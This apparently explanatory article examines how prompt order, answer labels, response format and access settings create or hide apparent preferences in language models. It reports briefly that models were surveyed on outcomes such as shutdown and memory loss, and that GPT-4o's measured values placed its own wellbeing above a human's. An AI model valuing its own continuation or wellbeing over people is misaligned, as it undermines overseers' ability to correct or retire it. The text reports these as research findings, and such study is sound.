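# When a model's apparent preference comes from the test: effects of prompt format, rendering and order

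## What is a model preference, and when is it an artefact of the test?

Language models are AI systems that write text one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one. Multimodal models also take in images or sound. In the past few years, researchers have run many experiments on what such models prefer, such as which tasks they choose, which outcomes they rank above others, and which source they follow when two disagree. Developers have started to act on these questions. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, committed in November 2025 to question every model before retiring it and to publish the answers. But every finding about preferences comes from a test, and some findings depend on details of the test that are irrelevant to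 the question.

In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small multimodal model, factual questions. Each question came with two pieces of evidence that supported different answers, one as text and the other as an image of text. On one of their two question sets, the model followed the text about five times as often as the image when the text came last. When the image came last, it followed the image more than six times as often as the text. A researcher who tested only one order would have reported a strong preference for whichever format came last.

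### Preference as a tendency to choose

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, which leaves aside whether a model is conscious or feels pleasure. In this sense, a tendency to follow one source over another is also a preference. Preferences are a matter of probability, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. A single choice of a poem over a spreadsheet is therefore very weak evidence of a preference, while 80 such choices in 100 are much stronger evidence.

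A stated preference is what a model says it would choose, while a revealed preference is what it does when it must carry out the choice. Most earlier studies collected stated preferences. In an influential 2025 paper, Mazeika and colleagues described two outcomes to a model and asked which it preferred. Wang and colleagues had each of 20 models name a task on the first line of its reply and then do that task. The tasks included sorting words alphabetically, inventing metaphors, answering questions from Quora and starting on professional assignments. (The researchers cut off the professional assignments after 300 tokens to save money, but a model had no information about this limit when it chose.) *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same design, with an instruction that begins "Pick one task to complete."

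The case for revealed preferences comes from economics, where what people say in surveys often differs from what they buy. *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites evidence of a similar difference in language models. Wang and colleagues liken their design to experiments in which a participant does best by choosing honestly. The parallel seems imperfect, because a person who picks the wrong gamble loses money, whereas nobody knows whether a model loses anything by doing an hour's worth of alphabetical sorting. But the model's choice does determine what it does next, unlike its answer to a hypothetical question. For this reason, Wang and colleagues don't treat an experiment by other researchers, in which a model was told it controlled a runaway trolley, as a test of revealed preferences. The model faced no actual choice.

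Making the model do the task does not remove the influence of the test, because the prompt still presents the two options in some order and under some pair of labels.

### The forced choice and its scores

To rank many options, researchers usually have the model compare them in pairs. In a pairwise forced choice, the model sees two options, A and B, in each trial and must pick one, so it cannot answer that it is indifferent. In the Quora experiment, Wang and colleagues gave each model 900 such pairs, drawn from 200 questions in ten categories.

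They then turned the choices into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula that gives every option i a single score u_i. The probability that the AI model chooses i over j depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j)))

Suppose that writing metaphors has a score of 1.5 and sorting words a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is 0.73, so the formula predicts that the model will choose metaphors 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. The difference between the scores is also the log-odds of the choice, the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27. To fit the formula, researchers search for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Wang and colleagues also add a mild penalty on extreme scores. Some researchers convert the scores to Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, by multiplying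 them by 400/ln(10), or roughly 174. Wang and colleagues found that the most and least preferred question categories were typically more than 600 Elo points apart. A gap of 600 points corresponds to a 97% chance of choosing the higher-scoring category.

The formula returns scores for any set of choices, whatever produced them. With a model that always answers A, metaphors would get an enormous lead if they were listed under A in every trial, and no lead if they were listed there in half the trials. Wang and colleagues therefore randomise the order and add a term for position to the formula. A single score per option also cannot represent circular choices. A model that chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X equally often gets three equal scores, the same as a model that picks at random, so Wang and colleagues measure circularity separately.

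### The conflict test

Measuring which source a model follows requires a different method. In a conflict test, the researcher gives the model sources that support different answers, asks a factual question, and infers the preference from the answer, without asking the model which source it trusts.

One of the competing sources can be the model's own stored knowledge, meaning what it answers when given no evidence. Lee and colleagues began by identifying this knowledge. They gave the model each question five times as a multiple-choice item, with "none of the above" among the options, and kept the question only if all five answers agreed. Because stored knowledge differs between models, each model had its own set of questions. Lee and colleagues note that some earlier work skipped this check or assumed that the model's stored knowledge was always correct, so a model that seemed to follow the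 evidence might have been repeating its stored answer.

Lee and colleagues then ran the test in two versions. In the single-evidence version, the model received one passage that contradicted its stored answer, either as text or as a picture of the same text. In the multi-evidence version, it received a text and an image that supported two different answers, both at odds with its stored one. In this second version, they also swapped which answer came as text and which as image, and averaged the results, so that a preference for the more plausible answer would not be mistaken for a preference for its format. They asked each question three times and counted the model as following a source only if all three replies matched it.

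Their summary score compares the rate F_I at which the model follows the image with the rate F_T at which it follows the text:

G = 100 × (F_I − F_T) / (F_I + F_T)

G runs from −100 (text only) to +100 (image only). If a model follows the image 60% of the time and the text 20% of the time, G is 50, but it is also 50 when those rates are 6% and 2%. A large G can therefore come from few answers, and Lee and colleagues also report the plain percentage-point differences.

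### Defining an artefact

The setup of a test is everything in it besides the content being compared: the order of the options, their labels, the answer format, image appearance, the instructions, the access settings and the scoring. An artefact is a finding that some feature of the setup produces, erases or reverses, even though that feature should not matter to the question. Researchers can test for an artefact by changing the feature, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the finding holds. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) apply this idea to surveys of models' cultural values, asking whether the results are a property of the model or an "artifact of evaluation design".

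The hard part of the definition is deciding what "should not matter". *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) explains that theories of rational choice assume a preference stays the same under equivalent descriptions of the options (description invariance) and equivalent methods of asking (procedure invariance). Someone still has to judge what counts as equivalent, and that depends on the question. For example, the order of two tasks on a page has no bearing on which task is better, but the order of two news reports may bear on which to believe if the prompt implies that the later one is more recent.

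Many changes in a model's answers are reasonable responses to context. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six models a published survey on water quality, in which the model advises a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at a given annual tax. In all 33 comparisons that could be scored, the models would accept a lower tax for a river basin that did not contain the household's home. In 69 comparisons of income, the tax they would accept never fell as income rose. These answers changed with the prompt, as they should have. *Social Priors* also varies who benefits from a task: a user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. If a model's choices change with the beneficiary, that is information about its preference.

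A feature of the test that should not matter can distort the result in four ways. It may create a preference. For example, Khan and colleagues report that a published finding about how models value different outcomes failed to replicate once the model could answer that it was indifferent. It may reverse a preference, as the order of the evidence did for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It may erase one, so that a model that chose by content under one format chooses regardless of content under another. Or it may mask one, so that the tendency is still there but the recorded answers do not show it.

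A small calculation shows how masking works. A model might give the letter A a probability of 0.95 when the metaphor task is labelled A, and 0.85 when it is labelled B. If the software always outputs the more probable letter, the answer is always A, and the two tasks tie over both orders. But the probabilities favour metaphors. The log-odds of choosing metaphors, averaged over the two orders, are about 0.6, which corresponds to a 65% preference.

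In practice, it can be hard to tell a preference from an artefact. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models in the water-quality survey, voted yes in all 600 of its first-round votes, even at a tax of $3,000 a year. When Alexander and Kling asked it to name the highest acceptable tax for a richer household, its median answers were between $575 and $1,650. The voting format either hid or removed the limit that appeared in answers to the open question, and we can't tell which from the votes alone. Alexander and Kling add that they did not swap the order of "Yes" and "No", so a bias towards yes could explain why the model voted yes at every tax level.

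If a model shows a preference under one setup but not under another, either the first setup created the preference or the second erased it. The two results would look the same in either case, so calling the preference an artefact of the first setup requires some other reason to trust the second.

### Chance and lack of ability

Some of the variation in a model's answers is due to chance rather than an artefact of the test. Alexander and Kling drew ten votes at each tax level, and with ten votes a share near one half has a standard error of about 0.15. A change from six yes votes to four after a rewording could therefore easily occur between two runs of the same wording. Identifying an artefact requires comparing the effect of the change with the variation from repeating the same input.

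A model may also lack an ability that the test assumes. If it cannot read a blurred image, it will follow the text and appear to prefer text. Testing the ability separately can distinguish this from a real preference. The single-evidence version of the conflict test partly does this by showing the model only one passage, as either an image or text. On the question set from the opening example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the passage slightly more often when it was an image. Illegible images are therefore unlikely to explain why the model shifted towards text when the text came last.

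### Shoppers and identical stockings

Psychologists found these problems in people long before anyone tested a language model. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row and said which was of the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the shares from left to right as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. When asked for their reasons, none of the passersby mentioned position, and when asked directly about it, almost all denied that it had played a part.

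When goods are identical, there is no difference in quality to prefer, so any preference that appears must come from the setup. Nakajima and colleagues describe an experiment that confirms this by changing which hand participants used to pick goods from a shelf. A blood-pressure cuff wrapped around one arm led some participants to use the right hand and others the left. Right-hand users took 62% of their items from the right-most row, and left-hand users took 63% from the left-most.

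People do not always favour the right-most option, though. A study in Californian supermarkets found that shoppers favoured the middle row, and *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues, 2006) found a bias towards the right-most option in only one spatial arrangement. A position effect can depend on the rest of the setup, which is a reason not to apply one test's correction to another.

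Many writers have cited the stocking experiment as proof that people cannot know their own minds. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes that inference, arguing that it confuses the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. The position effect does not depend on who is right about introspection. But people denied that position had influenced them, so a chooser's own explanation may not be a reliable check for an artefact.

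### Bets that change places

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) describes a harder case. The study paired safe bets with long shots of nearly equal average value. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet in each pair that they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students priced the long shot higher.

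Carelessness cannot explain the pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which each person has one true preference but makes mistakes, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. If p is the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet, p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295 to fit the first experiment, but it cannot exceed 0.25. The mismatches also went mostly in one direction. In 42.5% of the responses, people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, while in 3.1% they chose the long shot but put a higher price on the safe bet.

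They argue that the two questions direct attention to different features. People naming a price start from the amount to win and usually adjust down too little, while people choosing have no such starting point. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later traced most reversals to a failure of procedure invariance, above all the overpricing of long shots, in *The causes of preference reversal* (1990). Slovic warns that "overpricing" only describes the direction of the mismatch and does not make the choice the true preference. The result is an artefact in the sense that the ranking depends on how people are asked, but there is no neutral method for deciding which ranking is the artefact.

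Tests of language models have the same problem. Hung tested eight models' preferences among 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, using five prompt formats, including a forced choice and a request for an exchange rate between outcomes. Five of the models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis. Of the variation that distinguished one model's ranking from another's, 87.6% changed with the format and 12.4% held across formats. Some of the variation between formats may be legitimate, since an exchange rate and a yes-or-no choice are not obviously the same question. Even so, a ranking from one format was a poor guide to the ranking from another.

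### Two readings of an order effect

If a model changes its choice when the options swap places, it may have had no preference between them. On this reading, the test required an answer, the content gave the model no reason to pick either option, and the model chose by position. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) call such answers non-attitudes in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper on the human raters whose judgements developers use to train models. They cite a 1964 study in which many people, asked the same political question months apart, answered almost at random. The economists Grether and Plott set out in 1979 to discredit preference reversals and found that they persisted. In a passage Slovic quotes, they wrote that the inconsistency suggested that "no optimization principles of any sort" lie behind even simple choices.

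The other reading is that the model has a preference that the question helps to form. Slovic argues that people facing complex or unfamiliar options construct a preference on the spot from the considerations the question brings to mind, rather than consulting a finished list of values. The regularity of the reversals lends this some support. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, the size of the possible win affected people's prices but not their choices, while the reverse was true of the size of the possible loss. People were responding to real features of the bets, but how much weight they gave each feature depended on the question.

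This argument extends less clearly to order because, unlike the size of a win in a bet, an option's place in a list is not part of its content. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a person who weighs legitimate considerations differently in different contexts still conveys something about their values, while variation that tracks wording or order does not. A defender of the constructive reading could reply that order does affect choices through content, by changing which considerations stand out. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that position bias is concentrated where two options are close in value. This fits either view, since position may be deciding the choice when the model has no preference, or shifting a weak preference.

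Asking people about their choices did not settle the matter either. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 participants from their third experiment, which used real money, and pressed them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only when the experimenter showed how he could keep taking their winnings by trading the same two bets back and forth. The other two refused to change either answer and said both reflected their true feelings about the bets.

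## How much of a forced choice comes from position, and does balancing the order fix it?

In most forced-choice tests, the first option is also labelled A. A model's answer can therefore depend on an option's position or letter as well as its content, though only the content is relevant. Researchers usually correct for this by counterbalancing, which means showing each option equally often in each position, or under each letter, and averaging the answers. This stops position from favouring one option over another, but it also makes preferences look weaker than they are, and it can make a model that ignores the options look like one that finds them equally good.

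### Place, letter and content

An early study, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), tested 43 models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and GPT-4, on 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. Other researchers had been using surveys in this way to infer whose opinions a model represents. For each question, the team recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer letter (A, B and so on) as its next token.

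With the answers in the Census Bureau's order, the models' responses depended little on the question. Americans split almost evenly by sex, while most answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, but each model spread its probability about equally widely on both questions. The team then shuffled the answers, keeping the letters in alphabetical order, and measured "A-bias", the average probability of the letter A minus 1/k for a question with k answers. On a yes-or-no question, A-bias is 0.5 for a model that always answers A and 0 for one that ignores the letters. All the models showed substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with no more than a few billion parameters. Training a model to follow instructions made little difference.

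The team next averaged each answer's probability over the different orders. They measured the spread of the result with normalised entropy, which is 1 when all answers are equally probable and 0 when one answer is certain. For base models, which have had no training in following instructions, the entropy was close to 1 on every question, whatever the model's size. Instruction-trained models varied more between questions, but their answers were still closer to an even spread than to those of the US population. Even GPT-4, the best match to the census, was closer to it than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions. This undercut earlier claims about which groups' views models reflect, because a model's answers seemed to best match those of whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers.

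In this experiment, A always came first, so a bias towards the letter A looked the same as a bias towards first place. To separate the two, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran a further experiment on base models in which they also shuffled the letters, so that a list might begin with "B. Male" and continue with "A. Female". Both biases appeared on most questions, but label bias was more common, and position bias declined more as models grew. The team suspected the models favoured A because it often begins an English sentence. The word "I" begins even more sentences, so they replaced the label B with I, and the small models switched to favouring I. When they used letters such as R, S and N, label bias fell somewhat but position bias rose substantially, so neutral labels are not enough by themselves.

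*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports a more recent test, similar to the experiment with identical stockings. The prompt offered 12 models two investment portfolios, A and B, with exactly the same expected return and risk. A model scored 1 if it gave both letters the same probability and 0 if it gave one letter all of it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.84, but GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, which means that these two models chose the same letter almost every time.

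### Position terms in 20 models

Most tests compare options that do differ, so we also need to know how strong position is relative to content. Wang and colleagues measured this for each of their 20 models by adding a position term to the Bradley-Terry formula. The term is positive if the model favours the first option and negative if it favours the second. The first option was always labelled A, so the term combines the effects of place and letter. They estimated it separately for the Quora questions and the professional assignments, which come from the GDPval benchmark.

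Llama 3.3 70B had a position term of 964 Elo points on the work tasks, so it would choose the first of two equally attractive assignments at odds of about 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second option on the same tasks, at −639 points, or about 40 to 1. Its successor, Sonnet 4.6, favoured the first at +196, or about 3 to 1. The table gives the position terms for ten of the models, with the work-task figure converted into odds in the last column.

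| Model | Reasons before answering? | Quora questions (Elo) | Work tasks (Elo) | Odds between equal work tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 483 | 964 | 257 to 1 for the first |
| Mistral Large | no | −244 | 716 | 62 to 1 for the first |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | −71 | 410 | 11 to 1 for the first |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | −284 | 196 | 3 to 1 for the first |
| DeepSeek V3 | no | −374 | 5 | about even |
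| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no | −263 | −639 | 40 to 1 for the second |
| gpt-oss-120b | always | 95 | 346 | 7 to 1 for the first |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | always | −162 | 34 | 1.2 to 1 for the first |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | always | −64 | 16 | about even |
| GPT 5.4 | sometimes | −62 | −78 | 1.6 to 1 for the second |

For 11 of the 20 models, the position terms for the two kinds of task had opposite signs, although some were too close to zero for the sign to mean much. Mistral Large favoured the second of two questions but the first of two work assignments. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's position bias once and subtract it from later tests.

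Models that always or sometimes reasoned before answering had smaller position terms, averaging 94 points in absolute value on the Quora questions and 101 on the work tasks, compared with 230 and 417 for the other models. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning may let a model consider both options more fully. But the two groups contain different models, and the ones that reason are mostly more capable, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

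Position bias also affected the team's measure of circular choices, which used raw choices uncorrected for position. More capable models made fewer circular choices. When the team left out models with position terms of 200 points or more in either direction, this trend weakened only moderately on the Quora questions. On the work tasks, the remaining correlation was −0.25 across 13 models, which is easily consistent with no relationship. The team prefers the unfiltered result because they consider circular choices incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable if the question is how a model will behave, but the unfiltered result doesn't show whether more capable models have more coherent preferences between tasks.

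### What averaging does to a preference

To see what counterbalancing does, let d be the difference between two options' scores and a the position term, both in log-odds. The probability of choosing the better-scoring option is then:

When it comes first: 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + a)))

When it comes second: 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − a)))

Suppose that d is 1, so that without any position effect the model would choose the better option 73% of the time. If a is 2, the model chooses that option 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, for an average of 61%. If a is 6, the two figures are 99.9% and 0.7%, and the average is 50.3%. That looks like indifference, even though the preference is the same in both cases. A value of 6 is plausible, since Llama 3.3 70B's position effect of 964 Elo points corresponds to an a of about 5.5.

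Averaging therefore shrinks a preference towards an even split. For a weak preference, a position term of 2 removes more than half of the departure from 50%, and a term of 6 removes 99% of it. This matters most when researchers compare models. A model with a preference of 0.5 and no position bias chooses the better option 62% of the time. The model with a preference of 1 and a position term of 2 averages 61%, so the two look almost identical although the second model's preference is twice as strong.

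Averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages solves this. In the example with a = 2, the log-odds are 3 when the option comes first and −1 when it comes second, and their average is 1, the true preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses an equivalent calculation, taking the probabilities directly from models whose internal scores are public. Many companies don't publish these scores, so researchers have to estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, which fails when position bias is strong. If a is 6 and a researcher asks 20 times in each order, there is an 86% chance that the model will choose the first option all 40 times, leaving no trace of the preference in the data. Wang and colleagues pool many pairs, which helps, but choices that go against position are still rare. The margin of error they report for Llama 3.3 70B's position term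 on work tasks is 90 points, the largest in their results.

The same arithmetic applies to the survey study. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged probabilities, so a small model with a very strong A-bias would have shown a nearly even spread even if it favoured some answers. A mild preference also barely lowers entropy, since a 61–39 split still has a normalised entropy of 0.96. The results for larger base models, whose A-bias was weaker, are better evidence that content had little effect on the answers.

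### A model that seemed to dislike its own writing

This shrinkage can create a false finding in real data. In a 2025 study, Laurito and colleagues had five language models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model. They showed each pair in both orders and found that models tended to choose the model-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the results to test whether models especially favour their own text.

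Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over the human ones 63% of the time, about 20 percentage points less often than the other models chose Llama's descriptions. It picked the same position in both orders for 72% of the products, compared with 26% for the other models. Among the products where it chose the same description in both orders, it chose its own 83% of the time, and the gap with the other models, which had looked like a bias against its own writing, almost vanished. Mixtral showed an apparent preference for its own text, which vanished in the same way. Both gaps came from differences in how strongly position affected each model, even though every pair had appeared in both orders.

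Dropping the items on which a model picked the same place twice doesn't recover the preference either. If each choice is a random draw, the odds of picking the better option in both orders rather than rejecting it in both are exp(d + a) × exp(d − a) = exp(2d). The position term a cancels, but the preference's log-odds double from d to 2d. With d = 1, the model picks the better option on 88% of the remaining items, although the preference alone implies 73%. The 83% for Llama may therefore be too high, and the 63% is too low. Żatuchin recommends recording the position in every trial and including it in the statistical model, which makes better use of the data than removing items.

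Position effects were common in the 27 sets of choices for which Laurito and colleagues had recorded positions. In 18 of them, the model chose the model-written text more often in one position than in the other, by a statistically significant margin. Across the sets, models chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time. In the median set, the model picked the same position in both orders on 40% of items, which is hard to interpret alone because random choice would produce 50%. The effect was not always stable. In two runs of the same comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% and 49% of the time.

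### Close choices and reasoning

In the formula, the same letter is more probable in both orders whenever the position term is larger than the preference. This would explain why *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found position bias concentrated in close choices, in seven models with public scores. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, position decided none of 1,260 comparisons. It decided 14% when a higher return came with a higher risk, and 42% when the model valued the two portfolios about equally. These figures come from the models' exact probabilities, so random sampling did not affect them.

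The formula treats the position term a as constant, but in the same study Qwen 3 8B had a position term of +0.30 on one set of portfolio pairs and about −0.99 on pairs drawn at random from the same range of returns and risks, with the same prompt wording. Averaging each pair's log-odds over the two orders still works if the position effect on that pair is the same in both orders. Fitting a single position term to all the pairs is less reliable.

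Position can affect a model's accuracy even on factual questions, which usually have a clear answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. They put the correct answer under A for every question, then under B, then C, then D, and compared the accuracy scores. When the models answered directly in English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 3.6 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 15.3 for Qwen3-1.7B. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut DeepSeek-V4's gap to 1.5 points and Qwen3-1.7B's to 5.1, but left GPT-5.2's unchanged. Li and colleagues conclude that position has almost no effect on models designed to reason at length. GPT-5.2's gap was much larger on Chinese questions, at 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning.

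Reasoning had the opposite effect in the portfolio study, where it increased position bias. When the prompt asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, Llama 3.1 8B's position term rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and the terms for Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B also rose severalfold. Qwen 3 8B's term reversed sign, going from 0.30 to −1.14. The models also became more sensitive to the portfolios' returns, which could have offset the change, but position bias grew by more in all four.

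One explanation is that reasoning helps with a factual question by leading the model to the right answer, which can make the choice less close. A choice between return and risk has no right answer, and a model may start by favouring the option in one position and then write a justification for it. This explanation is incomplete, because the reasoning models tested by Wang and colleagues had fairly small position terms on choices that also had no right answer. Those models were trained in extended reasoning, while the portfolio study only added an instruction to explain. Neither result supports a general rule that reasoning removes position bias from preference tests.

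### Position lock

In the extreme case, a model returns the same letter whichever option it labels. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) call this position lock in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, and compare it to a student who always marks the first answer without reading the question. If an examiner swaps the order of the answers on half the exam papers, the student will choose each answer exactly 50% of the time, and the examiner may conclude that the student was torn between them.

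The team wrote 18 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as choices between consistency and mercy or between tradition and innovation. They posed each one 40 times in Korean to nine models, 20 times in each order, and asked for a single letter. If P is the share of the 40 draws in which a model chose a given option, its extremity is:

extremity = average over the dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

The index is 1 for a model that always chooses the same option on each dilemma and 0 for a model that always answers B, because balancing the order puts each option in position B half the time. Researchers use indices like this to judge how firmly a model holds its values, so a model that always answers B would appear perfectly neutral.

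GPT-5.5 scored 0.95, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06. To detect lock, Won and colleagues checked whether a model's most frequent letter was the same in both orders. It was the same on none of the 18 dilemmas for GPT-5.5, 11 for Opus 4.8 and all 18 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek answered B in 95% of its draws. On a dilemma about fairness, Opus answered B in all 40 draws, so its P was 0.5. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped places and chose the same side 93% of the time.

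Lock doesn't prove that content had no effect. It can mask a real preference, as it usually would in the worked example with d = 1 and a = 2. A model that tossed a fair coin for every answer would average about 0.13 on this index, because 40 tosses rarely split evenly. DeepSeek's 0.06 is lower, so even without the letters there was reason to doubt that it was merely undecided. A score such as Opus's 0.34 could come from mild preferences on every dilemma or from strong preferences on a few and lock on the rest. Opus was closer to the second case, with an extremity of 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where it was not locked and 0.17 on the other 11.

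### The effect of access settings

Won and colleagues got different results from the same models when they changed how they accessed them. They first tested Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 through Anthropic's command-line program, and DeepSeek through a general-purpose program that left it little room to reason. They then repeated the test through each company's API, the direct connection that software developers use, and again with reasoning enabled.

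| Model | Measure | Through a client program | API, no reasoning | API, reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | share of dilemmas locked | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| | share of dilemmas locked | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | extremity | 0.06 | no usable answers | 0.63 |
| | share of dilemmas locked | 1.00 | no usable answers | 0.22 |

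Opus would have appeared to have weak values if tested only through the client program, and fairly strong ones if tested through the API. Won and colleagues claim only that the low scores were not valid measurements of values, because the models were largely choosing answers by their letter. They do not claim that the reasoning condition shows a model's true values.

The cause of the change is less clear. For the two Claude models, the whole rise in extremity came with the switch to the API, before the team enabled reasoning. A likely factor is the client's system prompt, the instructions that a program sends before the user's message. When the team added a generic system prompt for AI agents to the API test, Opus's choice shares moved by 0.17 on average and Sonnet's by 0.13. The prompt also stopped Opus from refusing to answer, which it had done in 85 of 720 draws without the prompt. But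 Opus's answers still differed from those it gave through the client, whose actual system prompt is proprietary.

The evidence that reasoning caused the later fall in lock is weaker, at least for Opus. Even at the highest effort setting, Opus reasoned in only 127 of 720 draws, and on half of the dilemmas it never did. A later model, Claude Opus 5, was locked on at most one of the 18 dilemmas in English at every effort setting, including two at which it didn't reason at all. The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek, whose lock fell from 18 dilemmas to four when it had room to reason, but its client program changed at the same time.

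The counts are also small, since Opus's three lock figures represent only 11, seven and four dilemmas. An indifferent model would often give the same majority letter in both orders by chance. With 20 draws in each order, A and B each have a 0.412 chance of winning a majority. The chance that the same letter wins twice is 2 × 0.412², or 0.339, which is about six dilemmas out of 18. DeepSeek's 18 are far above this level, and Opus's 11 are probably above it (p ≈ 0.017). Sonnet's nine could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12), and Won and colleagues treat its lock as undetermined. By the same standard, the fall from seven dilemmas to four after they enabled reasoning for Opus is weak evidence of a real change.

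The team reports a correlation of −0.986 between extremity and lock across the nine models, but most of it follows from how the two measures are defined. A locked dilemma usually has a P close to 0.5 and adds almost nothing to extremity, so a model that is locked on more dilemmas will almost always have a lower extremity score. The team acknowledges this and relies on the repeated tests instead.

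### Why differences in direction survive

Balancing the order preserves the direction of a model's preference. In the formula, a positive d always puts the average above 50%, however large the position term is. The preference adds to the position effect in one order and works against it in the other, so the model chooses its preferred option when that option is first more often than it chooses the alternative when the alternative is first. Position bias can bring the average arbitrarily close to 50%, but not below it. When the average is that close, sampling error can still push the measured result below 50%.

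Won and colleagues counted the dilemmas on which two models took opposite sides, each by a margin of more than 0.1. Grok-3 and GPT-5.5 disagreed this way on ten of the 18 dilemmas. Between Grok-3 and each of five other models, such disagreements made up 73% to 88% of the total difference in their choices, although these percentages are imprecise with only 18 dilemmas. Across all 36 pairs of models, the team found 136 such disagreements, and 113 when they raised the margin to 0.16.

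This method can show that two models disagree, but not that they agree. DeepSeek had no disagreements in direction with any other model because it never took a side. The method also doesn't control for other changes in the setup. Opus 4.8 switched sides on four of the 18 dilemmas between the client program and the API. When the team translated the dilemmas from Korean into English, each of the eight retested models switched sides on two to six of them.

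## Can the answer scale or response format create a preference?

A forced choice rules out a neutral answer, so it may turn indifference into an apparent preference. The best-known dispute over this problem concerns OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group of researchers found that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When another group gave it an answer scale with a midpoint, it expressed no preference between any two countries.

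### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined whether models have coherent values or only repeat opinions from their training data. They wrote 500 short outcomes, ranging from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and had 23 models compare them in pairs. They presented each pair as observations about the state of the world, asked which implied state the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times in each order and pooled the 20 answers into one probability.

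They turned these probabilities into scores with a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry formula. It assumes that an outcome's score varies from trial to trial around an average μ, with variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so two outcomes with equal averages each win half the time. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's scores predicted its majority choice on 92% of the pairs they had left out of the fitting. For a simulated model that answered at random, the figure was 50.3%, so GPT-4o's choices were far from random overall. But the left-out pairs were drawn at random from a list on which many comparisons are easy, so the 92% is weak evidence about close comparisons.

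To compare lives, the team varied the number of people as well as their country. For each country X, they fitted a curve relating the score to the number of lives N:

U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X

Mazeika and colleagues used two such curves to calculate how many lives in one country scored the same as a given number in another. In GPT-4o's ranking of 11 countries, Nigeria, Pakistan and India came top, and Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States came bottom. About ten American lives scored the same as one Japanese life. The same method gave about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and it placed GPT-4o's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright. They interpret the exchange rates as values that become visible only across many choices.

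### How a slight lean can produce a ratio of ten to one

An exchange rate depends on two things: the gap between the countries, and how strongly the model's score rises with the number of lives, which is the slope a. If both countries have the same slope, the number of American lives that matches one Japanese life is:

exp((b_Japan − b_US) / a)

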